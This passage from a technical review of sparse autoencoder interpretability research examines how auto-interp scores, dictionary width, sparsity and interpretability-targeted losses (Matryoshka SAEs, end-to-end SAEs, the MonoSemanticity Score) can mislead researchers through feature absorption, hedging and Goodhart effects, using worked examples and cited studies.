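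The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents and an L0 of 107. From a sample of 10,000 latents, it included the 2,061 that had enough examples and were still active on at least 90 percent of their own passages after those passages were shortened. Of these, 1,347 had an auto-interp score of at least 0.9. Most of these high-scoring latents responded reliably to the new texts, but 82 (6 percent) were active on at most half of the texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

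To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a latent's activating passages without knowing where each text came from. The raters judged 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a high-scoring latent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine activating texts. Some failures may still come from the method. Eight high-scoring latents had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the new texts often began with the trigger word, so the network had no context before it.

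Sensitivity also declined with width. In Gemma Scope, SAEs with 65,000 latents averaged between 0.92 and 0.94, and those with a million averaged between 0.85 and 0.87. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues corrected for how often latents are active. The comparison covers only the latents that passed the filter, which removed 51 percent at the smallest width and 79 percent at the largest. The latents that passed may be simpler than those removed.

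Tian and colleagues report the same decline in the smaller SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained. The evidence is less clear for these SAEs, because their reported filtered averages are all about 0.98, whether the dictionary has 4,000 latents or 65,000.

Within the million-latent SAE, latents with higher auto-interp scores tended to be slightly more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.24. Across Gemma Scope dictionaries, however, wider dictionaries have higher average scores but lower average sensitivity. A researcher who selects by score may therefore gain a little sensitivity when choosing latents from one dictionary but lose some when choosing a dictionary size.

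### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. Absorption results from the way SAEs are trained. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 words that start with S, 100 of which are the word "short". The network represents "starts with S" in one direction and "short" in another. An SAE with two latents can encode these words in two ways.

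| Code | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Active on all 1,000 words | Active on 100 words, adds the direction for "short" | 1,100 |
| Absorbing | Active on the 900 other words | Active on 100 words, adds both directions | 1,000 |

Both codes reconstruct every word perfectly. The absorbing code has 100 fewer activations because it uses one latent for "short" where the separate code uses two, so it incurs a lower sparsity penalty. But its first latent no longer means "starts with S".

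Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption also pays. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", at right angles and both of length one. Let $\delta$ measure absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The first latent responds to $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and writes $f_1$. The second responds to $f_2$ and writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$. On the word "short" the activation vector is $f_1 + f_2$, so the latents have activations of $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

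$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The $\delta$ terms cancel, so the copy is exact at any level of absorption. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is, the average sparsity cost is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Among the S-words, $p_{11}$ is 0.1 and $p_{10}$ is 0.9, so the sparsity penalty falls steadily from 1.1 with no absorption to 1.0 with complete absorption. Training that lowers the loss will increase $\delta$, and the reconstruction error does not counteract this.

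The proof lets the second latent's decoder column grow longer than one, which standard training forbids. With that length fixed at one, the "short" latent would need an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, to write both directions at full strength. The total activation over the 1,000 words would then be about 1,041, still below 1,100. In designs that limit the number of active latents directly, activation strength doesn't matter, and absorption frees a slot for another latent.

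Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four synthetic features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature. If the general feature varied in strength, its own latent often stayed weakly active instead of switching off. A milder form of absorption appeared even when the specific feature sometimes occurred alone.

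### Missing words in a real model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation vector, to recognise that letter in Gemma 2 2B, then found the SAE latent that best matched the probe. They tested every Gemma Scope SAE of the two smaller widths for that model, and no latent recognised its letter as well as the probe did.

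In one SAE with an L0 of 59, the latent for "starts with S" reached an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most S-words but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity to the probe for S was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

The S component of the "short" latent's direction also affected the model's output. Setting this latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than removing any other latent did. When the researchers first took the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using a latent that a reader of its examples would label "short" to carry the information that the word begins with S.

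The rate of absorption rose with dictionary size and fell with L0. Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if the main latents for a letter did not activate at all and a single other latent clearly took their place, so they probably missed many partial cases. They also had to leave out the later layers, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token and removing a latent has little effect. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other model families, Llama and Qwen. Karvonen and colleagues, whose version of the measure also counts partial absorption, also found that absorption usually increases with dictionary size.

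The missing words barely lower a detection score because the test takes the latent's own behaviour as the right answer. If "short" is the only S-word in a text, the latent does not fire and the test counts the text as non-activating. The explanation "words that start with S" is wrong about that text, but this lowers the score only if the text is in the test. Suppose one random text in 1,000 is of this kind. A test with 10 random and 4 activating texts would include one about 1 percent of the time, and one of the 14 answers would then be wrong. On average, the score would fall by less than 0.001, although the explanation is wrong about a tenth of all S-words in the example above.

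An explanation that included the exception, such as "words that start with S, except 'short'", would gain equally little. The latent for "short" is token-level, and latents of that kind score well. Absorption can therefore leave a dictionary with two high-scoring latents, one of which has a misleading explanation.

### Too few active latents

Absorption involves features in a hierarchy, where one always implies the other. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that ordinary correlation is enough to corrupt an SAE if its L0 is too low. Their synthetic data had five orthogonal features, with two active on average, and one feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered the features exactly. A second SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started at the correct solution, but training moved it away. Its latents for the four features each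 picked up some of the fifth, or a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative.

A two-feature example shows why. Suppose an SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. The second latent points exactly at $f_2$, while the first points at an angle $\theta$ away from $f_1$ towards $f_2$. If both features have a strength of 1, the expected squared error is

$$P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

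where $P_1$ is the probability that only $f_1$ is active and $P_{12}$ the probability that both are. The correct dictionary has $\theta = 0$ and an error of $P_{12}$, because it loses one feature whenever both are present. Turning the first latent slightly towards $f_2$ recovers some of that loss, while the cost to inputs with $f_1$ alone is at first negligible. With $P_1 = 0.4$ and $P_{12} = 0.1$, the best angle is about 13 degrees and the error falls from 0.100 to 0.076. The SAE reconstructs better because one of its latents is wrong.

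This example rewards mixing whenever the features occur together, even by chance, but in the experiments with five-feature data, mixing disappeared when the features were uncorrelated.

On larger synthetic data, with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse. An L0 of 18, which was too high, also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, whereas the low L0 affected every latent. SAEs that started with too high an L0 recovered the features once it was lowered to 11 during training, but those that started with too low an L0 still had many wrong latents after it was raised to 11.

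Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs, including some for large models, have an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. However, some latents appeared cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others appeared more mixed, so the best L0 may differ between latents.

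### Too few latents

A dictionary that is too narrow mixes correlated features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give an example in which one feature occurs 20 percent of the time when another is present and 10 percent of the time when it is absent. An SAE without room for both can lower its reconstruction error by adding some of the second feature to the latent for the first, which they call hedging. An SAE with enough latents learned both features correctly despite the correlation.

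Here, hedging occurred with a sparsity penalty coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.1, because the mixed latent is active slightly more often than a pure one. This is consistent with the results on low L0 because dictionary size and sparsity interact. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, its latents were cleanest, though still partly mixed, at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. A researcher who reduces dictionary size to limit splitting and absorption therefore risks hedging and has to lower L0 as well.

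Auto-interp scores would be a poor indicator of either kind of mixing. In an example adapted from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a latent for French poetry might write a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature into the network. The latent could still be active on exactly the right texts, and the scorer never examines the direction it writes.

### How the score changes with L0

In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, and the sparser ones tended to get higher detection scores. Karvonen and colleagues similarly find that a lower L0 often helps human interpretability. Other measures are best at different L0 values.

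| Measure | L0 with the best results | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Detection score | 32 better than 128 | Balagansky and colleagues |
| Recognising first letters with one latent | 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers, 50 to 100 in the second | Chanin and colleagues |
| Sparse probing on over 100 tasks | About 200 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
| Sensitivity | Higher values | Tian and colleagues |
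| Absorption and causal editing | Higher values | Karvonen and colleagues |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise and do not think any one value suits every task. The first-letter results may explain why detection scores are better at low L0. In those results, latents in low-L0 SAEs tended to be active on few wrong words but to miss many right ones, and the pattern was reversed in high-L0 SAEs. Missed words hardly lower a detection score, for the same reason that absorption hardly lowers it, but a latent that is active on unrelated words is difficult to explain.

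A higher L0 doesn't always lower the score. Balagansky and colleagues also trained one SAE, called HierarchicalTopK, to minimize its average reconstruction error when using only its strongest latent, its two strongest, and so on up to 128. Its detection score was almost the same at an L0 of 128 as at 32. In an ordinary SAE with 128 active latents, the weaker ones only have to improve a reconstruction that many others already contribute to. HierarchicalTopK's objective also rewards each latent for being useful when few others are active, which may make the latent easier to describe. The comparison covers one layer of one model, so the size of the benefit in other layers and models is uncertain.

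These teams trained SAEs for reconstruction and sparsity, or used SAEs that others had trained that way. None of them chose a width or an L0 to maximise an auto-interp score, and those that report such scores computed them afterwards. The clearest evidence of harm therefore concerns the training objective. In synthetic data, where the true features are known, pushing sparsity too far made the latents worse while the reconstruction looked better than the correct dictionary's. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, with sparsity and reconstruction as the proxy.

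The case against tuning for the auto-interp score is more indirect. Increasing width raises the score, as does lowering L0 in the common designs. Both changes also increase absorption and reduce sensitivity, so a researcher who tunes for the score would probably make both problems worse. A direct test would select width and L0 by score on one set of latents, then compare the chosen SAE's absorption and sensitivity with those of an SAE selected some other way.

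### Choosing a size by description length

One proposed remedy is to penalise larger dictionaries. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send explanations of activation vectors in as few bits as possible. They argue that optimising only reconstruction and sparsity leads to extremely wide and sparse dictionaries. They propose using minimum description length instead, which favours accurate and short explanations.

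A simple code shows how this limits width. Naming one latent out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, while naming one out of about a million takes 20. If the smaller dictionary needs 100 active latents, naming them takes 1,600 bits, and the larger one matches that total only if it reaches the same accuracy with 80. For the unlimited dictionary with an L0 of 1, naming the one active latent would take an unlimited number of bits.

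Ayonrinde and Pearce tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. The best features by description length were significant line segments. Features that memorised whole digits or represented tiny fragments did worse.

Minimizing description length alone might not prevent absorption. In the S-word example, the absorbing version is also shorter under the simple code, because it lists 1,000 latents instead of 1,100. Ayonrinde and Pearce add a second requirement, independent additivity, under which people should be able to understand each feature separately. An absorbing code fails this requirement because nobody can tell when the "starts with S" latent is active without knowing about the "short" latent. They also suggest hierarchical dictionaries, which could in principle record once that "short" implies an initial S.

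Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length can't be used to choose an L0 for a given width, because the method compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction, and changing L0 at a fixed width changes the reconstruction.

### Detecting an L0 that is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that needs neither text nor labels. If many latents have absorbed parts of the same features, their decoder directions should overlap more. For $h$ latents with decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_h$, the measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

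$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

In the synthetic data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. It had a clear minimum in the Llama model, but in one layer of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range and rose sharply only at low L0. In both models, probing performance was best at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise at low L0.

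The researchers therefore trust the measure more for ruling out values that are too low than for finding an exact optimum. Using the measure also requires training several SAEs at different sparsity levels, though some designs may need less searching. In the synthetic data, JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

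The diagnostic would itself make a bad training target. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so a dictionary that had learned nothing could also have a low $c_{\text{dec}}$. Where labelled data exist, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the diagnostic alongside tests such as sparse probing. They think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labels are often missing.

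## What happens when an architecture or training loss is built around interpretability?

Besides adjusting the width and sparsity of an existing design, researchers have changed the design itself so that training favours units people can interpret. Some changed the language model, others the structure of the SAE's loss, and a few added a measure of interpretability to that loss. The most useful evidence comes from cases where they also measured something that training did not reward.

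### Softmax linear units

Before SAEs, researchers at Anthropic tried to make a language model's own neurons easier to interpret. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues replaced the activation function, the step that turns each neuron's input into its output, with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and is largest for the neuron with the largest input, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. A feature therefore loses much less of its strength if it activates a single neuron than if it is spread across several. For example, if a feature gives one neuron in a layer of eight an input of 4 and the others 0, that neuron's output is about 3.55. If another feature gives four of the neurons an input of 2 each and the others 0, its input vector has the same length, but each of the four outputs is about 0.44 and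 the output vector has a length of only about 0.88.

Raters who did not know which model a neuron came from looked at texts that activated it. The share of neurons for which they quickly found a clear interpretation rose from 35 to 60 percent, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

On its own, the new function made the model worse at predicting text. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding a normalisation step after it, which shifts and rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size. In the example, normalisation gives both output vectors the same length again, so the feature spread over four neurons regains the strength it had lost. The researchers worried that normalisation was allowing the model to keep some features spread over many neurons at low strength, where they would be even harder to see than before. They still considered the change a net gain.

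The 60 percent is a share of neurons, and a network can have far more features than neurons. Raters who look at one neuron at a time don't see features spread across many neurons, so the share of readable neurons can rise while the share of features that anyone can find falls.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, made toy networks more monosemantic, meaning that more neurons responded to a single feature, without increasing the loss. They did this by changing which of several possible solutions training reached. The more monosemantic solutions had moderately negative offsets. Giving each layer more neurons also helped, but required more computation. Because the networks were very small, Jermyn and colleagues could explain how they worked, including the neurons that were still polysemantic. They could therefore rule out the kind of hiding that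 Elhage and colleagues suspected, which nobody can yet do for a full-sized language model.

### The nested loss of Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs change the loss to counter particular faults, including absorption. The SAE's latents have a fixed order, and training asks the first few to reconstruct the activation vector without help from the rest. It then asks the same of a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The reconstruction part of the loss adds up the errors:

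$$\sum_{m \in M} \left\| x - \hat{x}^{(1:m)} \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(1:m)}$ is the copy made with only the first $m$ latents, and $M$ is the list of group sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) used four groups, containing the first 6.25, 18.75, 43.75 and 100 percent of the latents.

The earlier example of 1,000 words that start with S, 100 of them "short", shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the small group and the "short" latent is only in the large one. The activation vector for "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. If the latents are separate, the small group reconstructs $f_1$ and leaves a squared error of 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed the general feature, the small group reconstructs nothing and leaves a squared error of 2. Over 100 occurrences, absorption now adds 100 to the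 reconstruction loss. It also removes 100 activations, which lowers the sparsity penalty by $100\lambda$. Complete absorption therefore reduces the total loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

Partial absorption can still lower the loss. At absorption level $\delta$, the small group's error on "short" is $1 + \delta^2$ and the sparsity penalty falls by $\lambda\delta$, so the best value is $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the SAE would absorb 5 percent of the feature instead of all of it. The nested loss may also cause a different fault, hedging, because the small group is deliberately too narrow for all the features.

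HierarchicalTopK uses a related idea, but it is trained to reconstruct well from whichever latents are strongest on each token instead of from a fixed group. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, it kept its detection score up at a high L0 without visibly worse reconstruction, since its explained variance remained among the best for its sparsity.

### What SAEBench found

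Karvonen and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other architectures on the eight measures in SAEBench. With 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 in the usual range, Matryoshka SAEs led on absorption, causal editing, sparse probing and two measures of how cleanly a few latents isolate a concept, but they did not lead on the auto-interp score. Their lead on sparse probing is small at most, since the team describes that result as "near best" in its web summary.

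One of the two isolation measures is spurious correlation removal. Researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on texts in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it also learns to use gender. They then set the latents most closely linked to gender to zero and test the classifier on texts with all four combinations. The score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

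where $A$ is accuracy and the ideal classifier learned from balanced texts. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.81 and the ideal is 0.95, the score is 0.6. The other measure, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than the others at a given sparsity, which is the traditional comparison, so a developer who used it to choose a design would have rejected them. Karvonen and colleagues also tested five architectures designed mainly to improve reconstruction, and often could not tell them apart on the benchmark. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* similarly found that SAEs developed for a better balance of reconstruction error and L0 did not necessarily extract more monosemantic features.

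This is good evidence for the nested loss, because it contains none of the five measures. The results also fit the proposed mechanism. In the other architectures, absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse as dictionaries grew. Matryoshka SAEs generally held steady or improved, and their advantage was small or absent in small dictionaries. But all five measures test in some way whether a few latents carry a labelled concept, so the results are weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.

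Targeted probe perturbation also failed a null test. SAEs trained on a finished one-billion-parameter Pythia model generally scored much higher than SAEs trained on a randomly initialised version, but not on this measure. Karvonen and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from this exception, because the classifiers were much less accurate on the random model to begin with.

A low absorption rate can be misleading. The benchmark's earlier results, from December 2024, suggested that the basic ReLU design had less absorption than other designs, but after the team improved its training method, the same design had the most. Karvonen and colleagues believe many latents in the first version were dead, meaning they never activated. A dead latent cannot activate in place of another, so a developer who selected for low absorption alone might have preferred a largely unused dictionary.

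Agreement between benchmarks is useful evidence only if they are independent. *CE-Bench* (2025) introduces an interpretability score that needs no language model as judge and reports that its ranking of architectures aligns closely with SAEBench's. The score includes a sparsity-related penalty, and the researchers set its size by searching for the value that agreed best with existing methods, so some of the agreement results from this choice.

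### End-to-end SAEs and the Goodhart objection

An ordinary SAE may spend many latents on details of the activation vector that hardly affect what the model predicts. Apollo Research's *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning* proposes training on the model's predictions instead. The researchers feed the SAE's copy into the remaining layers and compare the resulting probabilities for the next token, $\hat{p}$, with the original ones, $p$:

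$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. No term in this loss measures how closely the copy resembles the original activation vector.

The researchers raise the Goodhart objection themselves and reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to directly optimise measures of performance explained. This is a reasonable reply to the view that no measure should ever be a target. But "performance explained" here means that the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE replaces part of it. An SAE could achieve this by making later layers reach the same predictions in a new way, and its latents would then describe a computation that the original model does not perform.

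Apollo Research found signs of this in GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on simple stories. To explain the same amount of performance, ordinary SAEs needed more than twice as many active latents per token as end-to-end SAEs. However, when an end-to-end SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, the activations in every later layer were much further from their original values than with an ordinary SAE. End-to-end SAEs also didn't reliably find the same directions when trained from a different random seed, whereas ordinary SAEs did.

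The team had anticipated the first problem and also trained a version with extra loss terms for the reconstruction error in later layers. This version needed about as few active latents as the purely end-to-end SAE, and its errors in later layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE. Those small errors are not independent evidence, because training rewards them. The stronger evidence is that this version found similar directions from different seeds, which the loss did not reward. Its latents were also at least as interpretable as those of the ordinary SAE, both in automated tests and when researchers read through them.

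The reply to Goodhart works less well for the original loss than for the repaired one. When the only fidelity target was matching the original model's predictions, training raised the proxy but moved the internal computation away from that of the original model. Separate measurements of the later layers revealed this. The repair slows training, and results from two small models don't show that it works in general.

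### The MonoSemanticity Score

End-to-end training optimises a measure of faithfulness to the model's predictions. Other losses reward interpretability itself, which requires a score that is fast enough to compute repeatedly. Auto-interp scores are too slow for this. For image models, Pach and colleagues proposed the MonoSemanticity Score, which measures the similarity among images that activate a latent.

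A separate, already trained image model turns each image into a vector. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors, and $a_n$ is the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

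Pach and colleagues describe the score as a weighted average, but their printed formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights. Under that formula, a latent active on only a few images could never score near 1. Some latents in their results do score near 1, so they probably computed the weighted average.

The score is highest for a latent that responds to near-copies of one image. The table gives three invented latents, each active on three images.

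| Images that activate the latent | Similarity of each pair | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three photographs of one parrot, taken a second apart | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Two of those photographs and, weakly, a picture of a truck | 0.98, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.73 |
| A parrot in flight, a parrot in a cage and a drawing of a parrot | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50 |

All the activations are 1 except the truck's, which is 0.2. The last latent is the only one that represents parrots in general, and it has the lowest score. The score does not measure whether a latent is active on other parrots, so it does not penalize narrow latents.

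Pach and colleagues tested whether the score agrees with human judgement by showing people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asking which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions. The majority answer matched the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was 56 percent when the units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94 percent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This supports the score as a measure of visual similarity. However, people asked to choose the more similar set would also choose the three near-identical parrots, so the study cannot detect the score's bias toward duplicates.

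### How the score changes with width and sparsity

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. The SAEs had 1 to 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. In one layer, the best latent of a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.61 at the smallest size, 0.90 at 16 times that size and 1.00 at 64 times. At the largest size, the best latent scored 1.00 in every layer and with both architectures they tested. The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01.

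Comparing dictionaries by their best score is misleading, because a dictionary 64 times as large has 64 times as many chances to include a latent with a perfect score. A latent can get a perfect score by being active on just two nearly identical inputs. Across all the latents in one layer, the Matryoshka SAEs' scores rose until the dictionary was four times the size of the activation vector, then fell. Scores were mostly lower in the widest dictionary than in the narrowest, although the number of high-scoring latents kept rising as the dictionaries grew.

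The comparison with neurons is also flawed because some of the gain from 0.01 to 0.61 comes from sparsity itself, whatever the latent represents. A neuron in CLIP usually has some activation on every image. After rescaling, an ordinary image may have an activation near 0.5, so the score averages over nearly all pairs and stays close to the similarity of two random images, even if the neuron's strongest activations are all on parrots. An SAE latent is zero on most images, so those images don't count toward the score.

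For a given dictionary size, stricter sparsity also raised the scores but made reconstruction much worse. The SAE explained 74.9 percent of the variance with 50 active latents and 31.3 percent with one. Pach and colleagues settled on 20 active latents, which explained 66.8 percent, rather than the setting with the highest score.

The researchers also ran a test that did not use the score, in which they changed latents inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They set one latent at a time to a high value and asked LLaVA to describe a white image in one word. The answer's similarity to the images that activate that latent averaged 0.259, compared with 0.212 without the change. Correct pairs of images and class names averaged 0.283, and random pairs 0.185. Many latents evidently have effects that match the images that activate them. But the researchers took the first 1,000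 latents instead of choosing them by score, and they did not report whether high-scoring latents worked better, so the test supports the SAE more than the score.

### Trained, untrained and random

In June 2026, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared MonoSemanticity Scores for trained SAEs of several designs and sizes, an untrained SAE and random activations, using photographs of birds and of everyday scenes. The average score was similar in all three conditions. The score was designed for single latents, and the researchers acknowledge that averaging it over a whole SAE is a new use. The score may still help to rank latents, but the result counts against using the average to choose an SAE or judge a training method.

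The three conditions did differ on another measure. People had labelled the photographs with attributes such as the pattern on a bird's breast, and the researchers found the latents that best matched each attribute. They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a solid breast changed to a spotted one. The score measured whether the latents for "spotted" switched on and those for "solid" switched off. It dropped to near zero for untrained SAEs and random activations.

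Dictionary width also affected this measure differently. For TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, the match between latents and labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a smaller width and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries contained latents that correlated with an attribute in ordinary photographs without responding to the attribute itself. Large dictionaries also did worse on edited everyday scenes in most of the designs, and the researchers recommend moderate sizes.

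The MonoSemanticity Score may separate conditions poorly partly because it depends on the image model that supplies the similarities. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. A latent that responded to images at random should therefore score about 0.07 with DINOv3 and 0.52 with CLIP, which leaves a good latent much less room to score above chance with CLIP. The paper also shows latents that score fairly high with CLIP even though the images that activate them most strongly are visibly diverse.

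*Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a study of what image models forget as they learn new tasks, reports a more favourable result. Most of its latents scored well above a permutation baseline meant to represent random associations between latents and images. The study included only latents that passed an activation threshold, whereas the concept-annotation study averaged over all latents, so the two results may be compatible. Beating random associations is also a low bar for an SAE, because even an untrained one responds to the image model's vectors, and similar images have similar vectors.

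### Rewarding the score during training

Researchers have changed training losses with such scores in mind, sometimes by using a simpler stand-in. The reweighted loss of Cui and colleagues, which raised auto-interp scores on Pythia-160M by 3.8 percentage points on average, gives each dimension $i$ of the activation vector a weight that depends on its variance $s_i$:

$$\sum_i \gamma_i^2 (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2, \qquad \gamma_i = s_i^{\alpha}$$

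Cui and colleagues use high variance as a sign that a dimension is relatively monosemantic. With $\alpha = 1$, the score rose in all 12 layers, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it rose by about 1.4 points on average but fell slightly in two layers. A lucky choice of test texts is unlikely to explain gains in every layer. The score is also a fairer test because training did not reward it directly.

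The remaining worry is that the SAE may ignore low-variance dimensions. Suppose two dimensions have variances of 4 and 1. An SAE that ignored the second would lose 1/5, or 20 percent, of the total variance. In the reweighted loss with $\alpha = 1$, the two dimensions count for $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ and $1^2 \times 1 = 1$, so ignoring the second would lose only 1/65, or about 1.5 percent, of the weighted total. Training could therefore make latents easier to describe partly by letting the SAE ignore most of the activation vector.

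Cui and colleagues checked for this on synthetic data, using measures other than the auto-interp score. Reconstruction hardly changed, and the new loss recovered the true features better when many were active at once. For the language models, they reported the auto-interp score but not reconstruction error or any test of the latents' effects, so it is unknown whether the new loss made either worse.

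Their main experiment on images is more circular, because it used the same measure to weight the inputs and to judge the result. That measure was semantic consistency, the share of a unit's strongest images that belong to its most common class. The researchers gave more weight to input dimensions with high consistency, and the consistency of the SAE's latents rose. It also rose in a further experiment that used variance for the weights, so the shared measure does not account for the whole gain. But neither experiment shows that the latents improved in any other way.

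Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, go further and build a training objective on a score of this kind, which they call MonoScore. Computing it pair by pair is slow, because a million images form about 500 billion pairs. They derive a method that gives exactly the same result in a single pass through the images. For the weighted average above, this is possible because of an identity. If $e_n$ is the vector for image $n$, scaled to length one, then

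$$\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm} = \Big\| \sum_n a_n e_n \Big\|^2 - \sum_n a_n^2$$

The right-hand side can be computed from only two running totals, and a similar identity gives the sum of the weights. Because the score is so fast to compute, SAE training can reward semantically consistent activations directly.

The weighted average also shows which activations such a reward would change. Let $\bar{s}_k$ be the average similarity of image $k$ to the other images that activate the latent, weighted by their activations. If the latent is active on at least one other image, the derivative of the score with respect to its activation on image $k$ is a positive number times

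$$\bar{s}_k - \mathrm{MS}$$

Training for the score therefore strengthens a latent's response to images whose average similarity to the others is above the current score, and weakens its response to images below it. For example, the latent for parrots in general scores 0.50. The drawing has an average similarity of 0.45 to the other two images, so training would reduce the latent's activation on it. If that activation fell to zero, the score would rise to 0.60, but the latent would no longer recognise drawings of parrots.

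This is a prediction from the formula. In practice, the reconstruction part of the loss would counteract the change, because the SAE still has to account for the drawing, and the outcome would depend on the weight of each part. The pressure could also help by removing the truck from the latent that responds to two parrots and a truck. A researcher could not tell these two cases apart from the score, but could do it by training SAEs with and without the extra term and comparing their sensitivity, or their accuracy on labelled images.

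A loss can also target a suspected cause of unclear latents without rewarding the interpretability score itself. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) studies SAEs on a model that processes images and text together. In one layer, the average monosemanticity score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. The researchers attribute the difference to latents that mix objects, backgrounds and textures, and they add a loss term that makes activations line up with coherent regions of the image. This approach resembles that of Matryoshka SAEs, and the same kind of outside test would suit it. The gap between images and text may also come partly from the measure, since similarity scores depend heavily on the model that supplies the vectors. The new term could also make it harder to learn visual features that are not confined to one region, such as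 lighting.

### An earlier case: topic models

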